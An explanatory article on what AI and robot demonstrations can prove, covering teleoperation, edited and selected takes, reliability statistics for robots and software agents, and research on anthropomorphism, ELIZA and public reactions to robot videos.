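# Public reactions to AI demonstrations, and how hype shapes expectations of AGI

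## What is an AI capability demonstration, and what can it prove?

An AI capability demonstration is a public display, live or recorded, meant to show that an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do something. It may be a robot on a stage, a video of a program navigating a website, or a chatbot answering questions in front of an audience. Companies use demonstrations to attract customers and investors. The public often has little other evidence and uses them to judge how capable AI has become and how soon it might match humans in general ability.

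A genuine video of a humanoid robot folding a shirt on a table shows that the robot folded that shirt on that table once. It also shows that the robot's joints, fingers and motors are capable of the task and, if software alone controlled the arms, that a program exists that can fold a shirt at least some of the time. It doesn't show that nobody was controlling the robot off camera, that the robot usually succeeds, or that it could fold a different shirt in a different room, much less do the laundry.

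The laundry claim would be an announcement, which is a public claim about what a system can or will do, with or without a demonstration. A household would pay for sustained capability, which means doing the task reliably and repeatedly in ordinary conditions. Hype is publicity or expectation that exceeds what the evidence available at the time supports, so a hyped claim can later turn out to be true.

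The shirt-folding robot is an example of embodied AI, or AI that controls a physical body. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little step-by-step instruction. Many agents are purely software and work by clicking and typing on a computer. Robot researchers call the learned program that turns camera images and instructions into movements a policy. They also use "demonstration" to mean a recording of a human guiding the robot through a task so that a policy can learn from it, though "training example" is a clearer name for this.

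Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, but definitions differ, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) compares several. OpenAI's founding charter uses an economic definition, which leaves open which tasks qualify. Surveys of experts have often asked about machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) proposes the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, divides that into ten domains such as reasoning and memory, and scores systems with adapted human tests. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) points out that many definitions come from the companies that sell the models, and that each company tends to build its own model's best features into the definition.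 The choice of definition affects what a demonstration can show. Many human professions are manual, so a robot that folds laundry is direct, if small, evidence under the occupational definition, but it has much less bearing on a purely cognitive one.

### Who or what controls the robot

A robot in a demonstration may be pre-programmed, teleoperated or autonomous. A pre-programmed robot follows a fixed set of instructions, as in many dance routines. A teleoperated robot follows the movements of a remote human operator, who may wear a motion-capture suit or a virtual-reality headset. An autonomous robot acts without human control during the task. Its own software reads the sensors and chooses the next movement.

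One machine can combine autonomy and human control in the same demonstration. *Tesla Demonstrated its Optimus Robot* (2024), a blog post based on an interview with the roboticist Christian Hubicki, describes an event at which Tesla's humanoids walked out under their own control, then served and chatted with guests. Hubicki and other roboticists could tell from how the upper bodies moved that people were operating them. Tesla did not claim full autonomy, and by the post's account no operator lied to a guest who asked. But the operators were out of view, and a guest who did not know about them would have thought Tesla was years further ahead in autonomous control than it was.

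Each mode of operation supports a different conclusion. A teleoperated robot folding a shirt is evidence about hardware, namely that the hands can grip cloth and the link to the operator is fast enough. A pre-programmed backflip is evidence about motors and balance. In Science Friday's *What's The Reality Behind The Humanoid Robot Hype?* (2025), the journalist James Vincent repeated a phrase from Nvidia's director of robotics for a robot like this, "blind gymnast," meaning that it performs a perfect routine but cannot adapt to its surroundings. Only autonomous operation is evidence of whether the software can do the task.

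Footage alone may not show whether a robot is autonomous or teleoperated, because teleoperation is also a routine part of building autonomous robots. Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025) explains that researchers most often collect training examples by having a human operate the robot remotely. The same robot, shirt and table can therefore appear in both a teleoperated session and an autonomous test. In Jeremy Hsu's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (Ars Technica, June 2026), the robotics researcher Dipam Patel advises taking a video "with a very big pinch of salt" unless a company or paper explicitly states that the robot is fully autonomous.

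### What editing can change

Patel also advises paying attention to playback speed. Robots are usually slow, partly for safety, and companies sometimes show them at two or four times normal speed, not always disclosing it. A fold that lasts 40 seconds on screen at four times speed took the robot almost three minutes, so a full basket of laundry would take a long time.

Cuts can remove a fumble, a reset or a moment of human help. A company can also film many attempts and publish the best one, or prepare the setting so that the shirt is already flat, the lighting is fixed and the table is at the height used in training. It can do all of this without faking any footage. After criticism of its event, Tesla released a video that labelled the robot's control mode and the playback speed. This was an improvement, but according to the blog post on Optimus, the environment was still controlled and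 the number of takes was unknown.

A robot's human shape adds to the effect. Jonathan Hurst, a cofounder of Agility Robotics, told Ars Technica that viewers assume a robot that looks like a person and dances can do whatever a dancing person can do.

### How much one success is worth

Some simple probability shows how much the number of takes matters. Suppose the robot folds the shirt correctly in a fraction p of its attempts, and suppose the attempts are independent, so that one result does not change the odds of the next. The chance that it fails every one of k takes is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success fit to publish is therefore

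1 − (1 − p)^k.

A robot that succeeds one time in ten (p = 0.1) has an 88% chance of producing at least one clean clip in 20 takes (k = 20). A robot that succeeds nine times in ten has a 90% chance of producing one in a single take. The two are about equally likely to produce the same video, so a viewer who does not know how many takes were filmed has almost no grounds for telling them apart.

Long tasks pull the other way. Folding a shirt involves finding the collar, gripping a sleeve, smoothing the cloth and so on, and every stage has to go right. If a task has 20 steps and the robot completes each with probability 0.95, the whole task succeeds with probability 0.95^20, or 36%. To reach 90% overall, each step would need to succeed about 99.5% of the time. (A robot that notices its mistakes and tries again can do better than this, and the relevant figure for each step is the chance of success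 given that the robot has reached it.)

Editing removes most of that penalty. If the crew can cut after each step and film every step up to twice, the chance of getting a video that shows every step succeeding rises from 36% to 95%. An uncut shot of a long task is therefore stronger evidence than an edited one, even when both show the same shirt in the same final state.

A third calculation applies when a company films n attempts and publishes all of them, and none fails. The true failure rate f could still be well above zero, since an unreliable robot can have a lucky run. The chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − f)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for f gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the highest failure rate reasonably consistent with the run, which is close to 3/n unless n is small. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of embodied AI research, recommends this calculation for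 robot tests and gives the values for 20 and 50 trials. The values for other numbers of trials follow from the same formula.

| Trials, all successful | Failure rate could still be as high as (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1% |

The first row shows what the shirt video would prove if the robot had acted autonomously and the video had not been selected from several attempts. At the usual 95% confidence level, that one success would rule out only success rates below 5%.

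### Software agents over repeated runs

Researchers can easily measure the gap between succeeding once and succeeding reliably in software agents, because they can restart the same task as often as they like. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) did this in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, using OSWorld, a collection of tasks in desktop programs and web browsers. An agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs, but about 36% in all ten. Someone could therefore show real clips of the agent succeeding at more than twice as many tasks as it solved in all ten runs.

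The two figures also show how the failures are spread across tasks. In a single run, the agent succeeded about 58% of the time. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, it would have succeeded ten times in a row on fewer than one task in a hundred. It actually did so on 36%, which means that there are many tasks the agent does every time, some it never does, and roughly 42% in between where the outcome depends on the run.

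Part of that inconsistency came from the instructions. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote them to make the success criteria explicit, the share of tasks that the GPT-5 agent solved in all three runs rose from 45% to 58%. Cosmetic changes to the screen that were irrelevant to the task lowered the same measure for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 61% to 56%. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports similar inconsistency on other tasks. Of the 24 tasks that an agent passed at least once in five runs, it passed only 12 every time.

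In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether better models close the gap by themselves. They used 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and ran every task five times. The tasks came from two sets. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing and file handling. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers kept only the 26 airline tasks with sound answer keys. To measure consistency separately from skill, they took the agent's success rate p on each task, computed (2p − 1)^2, and averaged the results. A task scores 1 if the agent always passes it or always fails it, and 0.36 if the agent passes four times in five.

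Over 24 months, accuracy rose fast but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains in customer service and hardly any on GAIA. The overall reliability score combined consistency, resistance to small disturbances, and how well an agent's stated confidence matched its results. Newer models did estimate their own chances of success more accurately, and the most recent ones broke the customer-service rules much less often. Rabanser and colleagues used a single software set-up for each collection of tasks, and stronger models have come out since, so the gap between accuracy and reliability may be larger or smaller today.

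For some tasks, one success in many attempts is enough. If a checker can confirm the output, as with a formal mathematical proof, the user can discard the failures and keep the success, even if the system failed 99 times first. But when a failure does harm, such as tearing a shirt or refunding the wrong customer, the relevant measure is the success rate over all attempts.

### Why many trials in one place are not enough

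The 3/n rule limits the failure rate only for trials run under the same circumstances as the original n. Three hundred perfect folds of one shirt on one table put the failure rate for that shirt on that table below about 1%, but don't limit the rate for a damp shirt on a bed. Long broadcasts, such as the robot maker Figure's livestream, can remove the doubt about discarded takes, but their many repetitions still share one setting. Those repetitions may also not be independent. *Physical AI* warns that trials with a common set-up, operator or stretch of continuous running can be correlated, and that an episode of 1,000 steps still counts as one trial.

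A robot may pour one glass of wine, but the computer scientist Sergey Levine, a cofounder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, told Ars Technica that pouring from any bottle into any glass, wherever the robot happens to be, is much more difficult than a single backflip on stage.

Experiments suggest that a robot's success rate can drop sharply when conditions change. *Physical AI* collects several that used LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks. One policy that relied on a single outside camera succeeded 95.3% of the time under the standard conditions and 16.8% of the time after researchers changed the camera's position or angle. In another study, models that had scored above 90% fell to zero when the experimenters varied the objects, starting positions, instructions and surroundings. The models kept making the same movements after the inputs had changed, which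 suggests that they had memorised sequences of actions. These tests were simulated and deliberately harsh, but a viewer watching only the standard version would have seen the robot succeed almost every time.

### What better evidence looks like

Companies can disclose the control mode with almost no effort. A caption such as "autonomous, normal speed, third attempt" would answer most of the questions above. The blog post on Optimus argues that labels for control mode and speed should be standard.

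The number of trials and the number of failures also matter, but even research papers often omit the number of trials. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, reviewed 113 papers on robot hands that learn and found that only 70 state how many trials a reported success rate is based on, though the review may have missed some. The papers also define success differently. One counts a grasp as successful if the hand holds the object 10 centimetres above the table for 20 seconds, while another accepts half a second in simulation. According to *RoboLab* (2026), a success rate near 50% measured over ten trials is uncertain by about 30 percentage points in either direction, and reducing that to ten points takes around 100 trials.

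The TRI LBM Team shows what careful testing by a developer involves. It ran 1,800 real-world trials, with 50 for each combination of task, policy and condition, and made the comparisons blind and in random order. It also tested the policies in conditions that deliberately differed from training, and success rates fell on most tasks. The team reported that in 89 of 200 simulated attempts at turning a cup upside down, one policy left the robot in its starting pose until time ran out. It cautions against reading much into absolute success rates, because an experimenter can raise or lower them by making the task easier or harder. A company could change a "95% success" figure in the same way.

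When outsiders test a system, the developer no longer chooses the task. In *RoboArena* (2025), evaluators chose their own tasks and settings and compared pairs of robot policies without knowing which was which, over more than 600 episodes. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent effort of this kind, ran 5,699 paired comparisons between 17 September and 28 October 2026 at 124 sites, including homes, offices, food courts and factories. At each site, an evaluator made up a task from whatever objects were at hand, and two unnamed systems attempted it in turn on the same robot. The eight systems were five robot policies and three general AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

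No system succeeded more than 13% of the time in any category of task. The average success rate ranged from 30.7% on the tasks that evaluators rated easiest to 0.4% on the hardest. The general models did about as well as the specialised robot policies. Several of the researchers had helped to build one of the policies, MolmoAct2, so the testing was not wholly independent, although the blinding gives some protection against bias.

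Nguyen and colleagues also tested the five policies under conditions closer to those of a promotional video. For each of 20 fixed tasks, they recorded 100 training examples on the same robot and in the same place as the test, then gave each policy 25 attempts. The best policy succeeded in 93.6% of its attempts on a two-armed robot. The tasks and the versions of the policies differed between the two tests, so the difference between 13% and 93.6% can't be attributed to preparation alone. The results still show that a policy from the same family can look nearly perfect or nearly useless depending on who sets the task. Even with preparation, performance varied widely by task. One policy opened a drawer in every attempt but never put a marker in its holder, while another put the marker away 88% of the time but never opened the drawer.

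Results were worst on the humanoid Unitree G1, a walking robot with simple grippers for hands, where none of the five policies completed any of the five tasks. One of these was folding a towel, and the best policy met about a quarter of the criteria on average. The zero-failure rule also works in reverse, so 25 failures in 25 attempts put a policy's success rate on that task below about 11%. A policy with an 11% success rate would still have about a 90% chance of producing a successful video within 20 takes.

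## Why do people see general ability or a mind in a machine that does one thing?

People who watch a machine do one task often conclude more than the demonstration shows. They may infer other abilities, for example that a robot that folds a shirt can probably clean the kitchen too. They may also infer a mind, for example that the robot is trying to please its owner or gets frustrated when a sleeve slips. Ability and mind are separate, since a chess program can beat every human without feeling anything, and a newborn baby feels hunger but can do almost nothing. Most definitions of AGI are about ability, so someone can expect AGI within a few years and still think that no machine will ever experience anything.

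Anthropomorphism is attributing human traits, such as intentions, feelings or general skill, to something that is not human. *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) distinguishes it from anthropomimesis, in which a developer gives a machine human-like features, such as a humanoid's head, hands and voice. Viewers do the anthropomorphising, and they can do it to machines that nobody designed to look human.

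### From one performance to general ability

People routinely use a person's performance at one task to estimate how well that person would do at something else, according to the roboticist Rodney Brooks (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (Brooks, 2017) distinguishes performance, which is success at a particular task, from competence, which is the wider ability we would credit to a person who succeeded. For example, if a person tells you that a photograph shows people playing frisbee in a park, you can safely assume that this person knows what shape a frisbee is and roughly how far someone can throw one. Image-captioning programs of the time could produce the caption but could not answer questions about a frisbee's shape or how far someone can throw it.

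When an audience sees a machine do one task, it has to guess how likely the machine is to be able to do another. A person who can caption a photograph showing a frisbee can almost certainly describe a frisbee too, because anyone who has learned to recognise one has almost certainly seen one thrown. For a machine, the probability depends on how the developers built and trained it. An audience that has just encountered the machine has no way to estimate that, so it uses the probability for a person, which can be badly wrong. One of the robot policies that Nguyen and colleagues tested could always open a drawer but never put away a marker, and it is hard to imagine a person with that combination of abilities.

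In *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, Brooks states as a law that people who see an AI system perform a task immediately estimate its competence in related areas, and usually overestimate it by a wide margin. "Usually" is his judgement after decades in robotics, not a measured rate. He adds that the people who work with a system often make it look better than it is. For example, a search engine user picks the useful result from a page of them, and a Roomba owner lifts the robot vacuum cleaner out of trouble by its handle. Users who supply part of the intelligence this way may still credit the machine with all of it.

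People are sometimes right to infer competence from performance, though. Current chatbots can answer all of Brooks's frisbee questions because their developers trained them on an enormous range of text and images. Inferring general knowledge about frisbees from a good caption, which was a mistake in 2017, would usually be correct today.

### What appearance adds

Viewers also judge a robot's ability before it has done anything. Haring, Watanabe and colleagues, in *FFAB* (2018), call this form-function attribution bias, the tendency to infer what a robot can do from how it looks.

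Schramm, Dufault and Young (2020), in *Warning*, call the resulting gap an expectation discrepancy. For example, a hospital visitor might assume that a humanoid robot can hold a conversation. The visitor will be disappointed if they try and fail to talk with it, and may trust it too much if they never find out that it can't. *Warning* offers a framework for describing such gaps but does not measure them. The framework suggests one way in which videos differ from meetings in person, which is that someone who only watches a robot can't ask it a question, so nothing corrects their first estimate.

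Brooks argues in *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale* (2025) that a robot's appearance is a promise about what it can do and how smart it is, and that people will reject a robot that falls short. They expect a flat disc on wheels to clean the floor and do little else, but they expect a machine with a head, two arms and two legs to do everything a person can. He extends the argument to chatbots in *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots*. People who can write fluently on almost any subject usually also know a good deal about it and can reason about it, so users expect a fluent chatbot to be capable of any office job, much as they expect a humanoid to be capable of any manual one.

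### From movement to a mind

A viewer can see intentions in something that has no face, voice or limbs. *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, by the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel (1944), used a short silent film they had made by moving cardboard shapes around on glass. *Our storytelling nature* (Gottschall, 2021) describes a big triangle, a small triangle and a small circle moving around a rectangle with a side that flaps open and closed. At the end, the two small shapes disappear offscreen and the big triangle butts against the rectangle.

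According to the 1944 figures in UC San Diego's *Heider-Simmel Response Explorer*, 97% of viewers of Heider and Simmel's film described the big triangle as aggressive or a bully. For the circle, 75% used words such as "frightened" or "meek", and 61% called it female. The little triangle was described as brave or defiant by 47% and as sly or clever by 36%. The wording of the questions helped produce these answers, since one question was "What kind of a person is the big triangle?" But when Heider and Simmel asked another group only to write down what happened in the film, nearly everyone also described living beings.

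People interpret real robots in similar ways. In a doctoral dissertation, Zerka (2023) studied acts that could be either accidents or deliberate. People judged them intentional at least as often when a robot was responsible as when a human was. Zerka suggests that people think of a robot as a programmed machine that does everything deliberately. In that case, "it did that on purpose" may mean little more than "someone programmed it to do that", which doesn't imply a belief that the robot has a mind. Esposito, Rossi and Rossi, in *Exploring the Influence of Human‑Likeness on Attributing Intentionality to Robot Errors*, also say that people often explain robots' mistakes as choices, but that it is still unknown whether a human-like appearance makes them do so more. Viewers of a demonstration can easily make the same error when a robot stops above a shirt for two seconds. The robot looks as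 though it is considering what to do, but slow software may be the cause.

### ELIZA and its users

Typed words can have the same effect as movement. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, a program that held conversations by text. ELIZA searched the user's sentence for keywords and chose the highest-ranked one. It then split the sentence around that keyword according to a stored pattern and put the pieces into a stored reply, changing "I" to "you" and "my" to "your". For example, a rule for sentences beginning "I am" could turn "I am unhappy at work" into "How long have you been unhappy at work?" When ELIZA found no keyword, it used a stock phrase such as "Please go on" or returned to something the user had typed earlier.

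The best-known version of Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist who mostly turns a patient's statements into questions. Weizenbaum chose this role because it required no knowledge of the world. If a patient mentions a boat trip and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient does not conclude that the therapist has never heard of boats. Users likewise did not take the program's replies as a sign of ignorance.

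Weizenbaum recalled the reactions to ELIZA in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. His secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Some psychiatrists thought such a program could grow into an automatic form of therapy. Weizenbaum was troubled that brief contact with a simple program could produce strong delusions in normal people.

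The story about the secretary is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. A person can want privacy because someone else in the room might read what she types, whether or not she believes the program understands it. A psychiatrist can also think a program might help patients without thinking it has a mind. But ELIZA does show that a very simple program can keep up its side of a conversation when the person is willing to supply the meaning.

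### Three causes of anthropomorphism

In 2007, the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed a theory of why people anthropomorphise. *Anthropomorphism of Robots* (Crowell, 2019) describes the theory's three factors and reports an experiment based on it.

Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo called one factor elicited agent knowledge. People know far more about humans than about any other kind of agent, so they use that knowledge to understand unfamiliar things, especially things that look or move like a person. Someone who sees a humanoid robot with two lenses in its head will tend to assume it sees what a person would see from the same spot. In experiments covered in PsyPost's *the presence of eyes affects perception of mind in robots*, participants thought robots were more capable of acting and feeling when the robots were pictured with eyes. A test of automatic associations,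 which participants answer too fast for much reflection, showed the same link.

A second factor is effectance motivation, the need to understand, predict and control one's surroundings. People can readily use human motives to explain behaviour they can't otherwise account for. In one study that Crowell describes, participants watched two dogs and attributed more human qualities to the less predictable one. Chatbots are often unpredictable too. A chatbot may answer the same question well in the morning and badly in the afternoon because it picks words partly at random, and a user who doesn't know that may conclude that it has become lazy or moody.

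The remaining factor is sociality motivation, the desire for contact with others. People who lack company look for it more actively and may find it in things that are not human. This gives a lonely person who talks to a companion chatbot every evening a reason to see it as a friend, but it mostly doesn't apply to someone who spends 30 seconds on a robot video. The theory therefore implies that viewers see a mind in a strange new humanoid mainly because it looks human and they have no better explanation for its behaviour, while all three factors can apply to a companion chatbot.

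Crowell's experiment did not turn out as the theory suggested. In it, 99 students watched a video, about three and a half minutes long, of a robot talking with a student about the robot's capabilities and college football. Half saw Nao, a humanoid less than two feet tall, and the others saw PeopleBot, a machine about five feet tall with grippers and speakers. Both robots used the same script and voice. Before the video, the experimenters told some participants that the robot acted autonomously and others that a person was controlling it from another room.

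Participants attributed humanlike behavioural traits more readily to PeopleBot than to the humanoid Nao, and humanlike social qualities more readily to the remote-controlled robot than to the autonomous one. Crowell suggests that Nao's size may have made it look like a toy, and that participants who knew about the operator may have been describing the operator. The second explanation applies equally to teleoperated demonstrations, where a guest who calls the robot witty may be correctly describing the person controlling it. Because the two robots differed in size as well as shape, the experiment cannot isolate the effect of a human form. *Extroversion-Introversion Design of Social Robots* argues more broadly that the theory of anthropomorphism has explained little so far because results conflict across robot designs and settings.

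### How viewers react to robot videos

People who comment on robot videos are self-selected, so experiments that assign videos at random give cleaner evidence about everyone else. In *I saw it on YouTube!*, Küster, Swiderska and Gunkel (2020) recruited 160 people online and showed each one of five real videos. Four showed a Boston Dynamics robot, either the dog-like Spot or the humanoid Atlas, demonstrating its abilities or carrying on while a human hit or pushed it. The fifth showed a Roomba.

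Participants rated Spot as more conscious than Atlas when nobody was harming either robot, although the researchers had expected them to attribute a mind most strongly to the humanoid. The video of the unharmed Spot showed it opening a door, and Küster and colleagues conclude that an unexpectedly human-like ability may be a stronger cue to a mind than a human-like body. The result might also reflect how readily people credit real dogs with feelings, or the robots' different actions. Appearance seemed to matter for sympathy, since participants thought that the mistreated Atlas deserved more compassion and protection than the mistreated Spot.

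The videos also affected views of AI in general. Participants rated their hopes for AI in transport, health, education, work and entertainment on a seven-point scale. The average was 5.49 after a video of Spot and 5.31 after one of Atlas, compared with 4.85 after one of the Roomba. Participants who watched a Boston Dynamics robot also agreed more strongly that AI would displace human jobs. A robot that walks and opens doors is little evidence of what AI can do in education, so viewers seem to have extended the leap from performance to competence from one machine to a whole technology. The experiment had no group that watched nothing, so it shows the effect of watching an advanced robot compared with a familiar one, not compared with no video.

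In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025), Yang, Li and colleagues looked more closely at reactions to abuse. They randomly assigned 201 people to watch one of three videos, each about 35 seconds long. In one, a person broke the legs off a six-legged robot. In another, people kicked and pushed a two-legged robot until it fell. In the third, someone hit, shoved and taunted a humanoid made by Unitree. Software tracked participants' facial expressions through their webcams, and participants then answered questions about how they felt.

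| Robot in the video | Perceived humanness | Reported anger | Reported guilt | Brief angry expressions per viewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-legged "Spider" | 2.01 | 3.04 | 2.70 | 0.01 |
| Two-legged "Two-Foot" | 2.52 | 4.19 | 3.46 | 0.42 |
| Unitree humanoid | 2.76 | 4.12 | 3.15 | 0.06 |

Viewers reported clearly more anger over the two-legged robot and the humanoid than over the spider. The two-legged robot also caused more guilt than the spider, but the difference in guilt between the humanoid and the spider was not statistically significant. Viewers' faces showed markedly more anger only for the two-legged robot, which also scored highest for eeriness. The three videos showed different kinds of abuse, so some of the difference in anger may reflect the difference between snapping off a leg and repeatedly kicking a robot that is trying to stand.

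People can feel sympathy for a robot without believing that it can suffer. One participant wrote that the spider robot was "not real and has no feelings" but that the video had still made them a bit sad. A researcher who measured only the sadness might have reported that this person saw a mind in the machine.

### What people say they believe

Most people doubt that machines have experiences when researchers ask them directly. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and a nationally representative sample of 825 US adults in May 2024. They defined subjective experience as having one's own point of view, with perceptions, such as sights and sounds, and feelings, such as pleasure or pain. Some respondents estimated the chance that AI systems with such experience would exist by given dates.

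| Median estimate | AI researchers | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI with subjective experience exists now (May 2024) | 1% | 5% |
| By 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| By 2100 | 70% | 60% |

The averages for May 2024 were 12% among researchers and 16% among the public. Both were higher than the medians because a minority in each group gave much higher estimates than the rest. In 2022 a Google engineer made headlines by claiming that a language model had developed subjective experience, and the medians suggest that this view was still unusual two years later.

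The public and the researchers differed more when Dreksler and colleagues asked which tasks an AI system could perform at a human level without subjective experience. Most of the public thought AI would need such experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. That view did not have a majority among the researchers for any task on the list. These beliefs affect how people interpret a demonstration. Someone who thinks only a being with feelings can write a good novel, and then reads a good one by an AI system, has to credit the system with feelings, find fault with the novel, or give up the assumption. A researcher who never held the assumption can just accept that the system writes well.

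People credit AI with social skill more readily than with intentions of its own. *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (Mathur, Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 200 US adults in April 2026, and 63.5% agreed that current AI agents have social intelligence. Nearly all who said they had met a socially intelligent agent meant a chatbot. On a five-point scale, participants gave agents 3.95 for being pleasant and sociable but only 2.94 for acting with purpose and following their own intentions, the lowest score of the eight statements. Their overall judgement of social intelligence also correlated more strongly with their rating for recognising emotions (0.64) than with their rating for having intentions (0.37). Participants had read definitions and seen pictures of chatbots and robots beforehand, and the sample was not meant to represent the whole population.

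### Names that describe a hope

Computer scientists have worried for decades that their own vocabulary misleads people, themselves included. In April 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott published *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* in a newsletter for the field. Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, describes it as an attack on three main mistakes, including one McDermott called "wishful mnemonics". A mnemonic here is a name that reminds a programmer what a piece of code is for. It is wishful when it refers to an ability the code may not have. Envisioning's *Wishful Mnemonics* lists UNDERSTAND, GOAL, BELIEVE and KNOW as examples.

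McDermott proposed calling the procedure G0034 instead, to test whether anyone would still believe that it implemented understanding. He also thought that the name of the General Problem Solver, a famous 1950s program that solved puzzles, had caused a lot of needless excitement. He would have preferred "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher".

The public now sees similar names in AI products. Several chatbots show the word "Thinking" while they generate intermediate text before the final answer, and companies sell versions that do a lot of this as "reasoning models". "Generating intermediate text" would pass McDermott's test because it doesn't imply, as "thinking" does, that the process resembles human thought. Brooks objects to "reasoning" because people who take the word literally will mispredict how well the technology works.

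Descriptions alone can change what people attribute to a robot. Wang and Krumhuber (2018), in *Mind Perception of Robots Varies With Their Economic Versus Social Function*, gave 151 people in London short written descriptions of four robots. Some participants read that the robots could do commercial work, such as guiding customers around a shop, and others that they could do social work, such as keeping lonely people company. On a scale from 0 to 100, the social robots scored 25.9 for capacity for emotion and the commercial ones 13.5. Ratings of their capacity for thought barely differed, at 68.3 and 68.5. The experimenters varied the robots' jobs, not verbs such as "thinks", so this is only indirect evidence about chatbot labels. But it shows that a company can make a robot seem more capable of feeling by calling it a companion, without changing the machine.

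### When it is right to credit a machine

Talking about machines as if they had minds is often useful because it helps people predict what the machines will do. Someone playing against a chess program cannot follow its millions of calculations, but can predict that it will take an undefended queen by assuming that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this approach the intentional stance. *When robots appear to have a mind* (van der Woerdt and Haselager, 2019) cites him among others for the point that people save time and energy by explaining behaviour in terms of mental states. Similarly, a user who assumes that a software agent "wants" to book a flight will correctly expect it to try a second website when the first one fails, even if the agent feels nothing.

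Observers can test whether the shortcut suits a particular machine by changing the circumstances and checking whether its behaviour still heads for the supposed goal. A robot that wanted a cup would reach for the cup wherever it stood. The policies that failed the altered LIBERO tests would have been easier to predict as machines repeating a memorised sequence than as machines that wanted something. A viewer who sees only one take in one setting cannot tell which description fits.

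People can also wrongly deny that a machine has an ability. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, the AI researcher Seymour Papert accuses Dreyfus, a philosopher and prominent early critic of AI, of treating his own failure to imagine how a program could do something as evidence that no program could. Papert thought Dreyfus's mistakes still mattered even though AI enthusiasts had made false claims. Among other things, he criticized Dreyfus's explanation of why machines could play checkers but not chess. By the end of the 1990s, a chess program had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

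Brooks has made a similar mistake, despite his insight into the opposite one. He wrote in his essay on the three laws of AI that large language models "cannot reason at all", and elsewhere he argues that this is because they only predict likely next words. Such models have since produced new mathematical proofs that software has verified step by step. Knowing that a model produces its output by predicting the next word does not tell us how hard a problem it can solve that way.

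Failures can mislead as much as successes. An adult who could not count the letters in a short word would be unlikely to manage advanced mathematics. But chatbots in 2024 sometimes miscounted letters while solving problems that most adults could not, so an embarrassing screenshot was poor evidence of what else they could do. On the question of minds, Dreksler and colleagues warn that people may become attached to systems that feel nothing or dismiss systems that might feel something. In their survey, both researchers and the public put the chance that humans could tell the difference at about 60%.

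## What do viewers write under robot videos?

Viewers leave thousands of comments under popular robot videos, and they choose what to write about, whereas an experimenter who asks how conscious a robot seems has already suggested that it might be conscious. Several research teams have collected comments on robot videos and sorted them by hand or with software. Admiration, jokes, unease, pity, sexual remarks and fears about jobs or a robot takeover all recur, in proportions that depend partly on the robot's appearance and partly on what happens in the video.

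### The uncanny valley in the comments

In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like robots more as the robots become more humanlike, until they look almost human. At that point small flaws make them eerie and liking drops sharply, recovering only for figures that closely resemble a real person. This dip is called the uncanny valley. *Perceiving Artificial Agents* (Ratajczyk, 2025) recounts Mori's example of someone who shakes a hand, thinking it is a living one, and then realises it is artificial. Mori also expected movement to strengthen the effect, but he ran no experiments.

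Strait, Aguillon and colleagues (2017), in *The Public's Perception of Humanlike Robots*, looked for the effect on YouTube. They picked 24 videos, half of machine-like robots such as Honda's Asimo and half of very humanlike ones such as the Geminoids, androids from Hiroshi Ishiguro's laboratory in Japan. They took the top 50 comments from each video. Three assistants who did not know the hypotheses labelled each comment positive, neutral or negative, and noted any mention of creepiness, lost jobs or a robot apocalypse.

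On a scale from −1 (all negative) to 1 (all positive), comments averaged 0.36 for the machine-like robots and −0.15 for the humanlike ones. About 22% of comments on the humanlike robots mentioned creepiness or something similar, compared with 5% of comments on the machine-like ones. Hover, Velner and colleagues (2021), in *Uncanny, sexy, and threatening robots*, used a similar method on 1,788 comments from 27 videos, and again the very humanlike robots drew more negative comments than moderately humanlike ones.

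Both results fit Mori's proposal, but neither study could have shown a valley, because each compared only two groups. Such a comparison can show which group people like less, but not whether liking rises, falls and then rises again.

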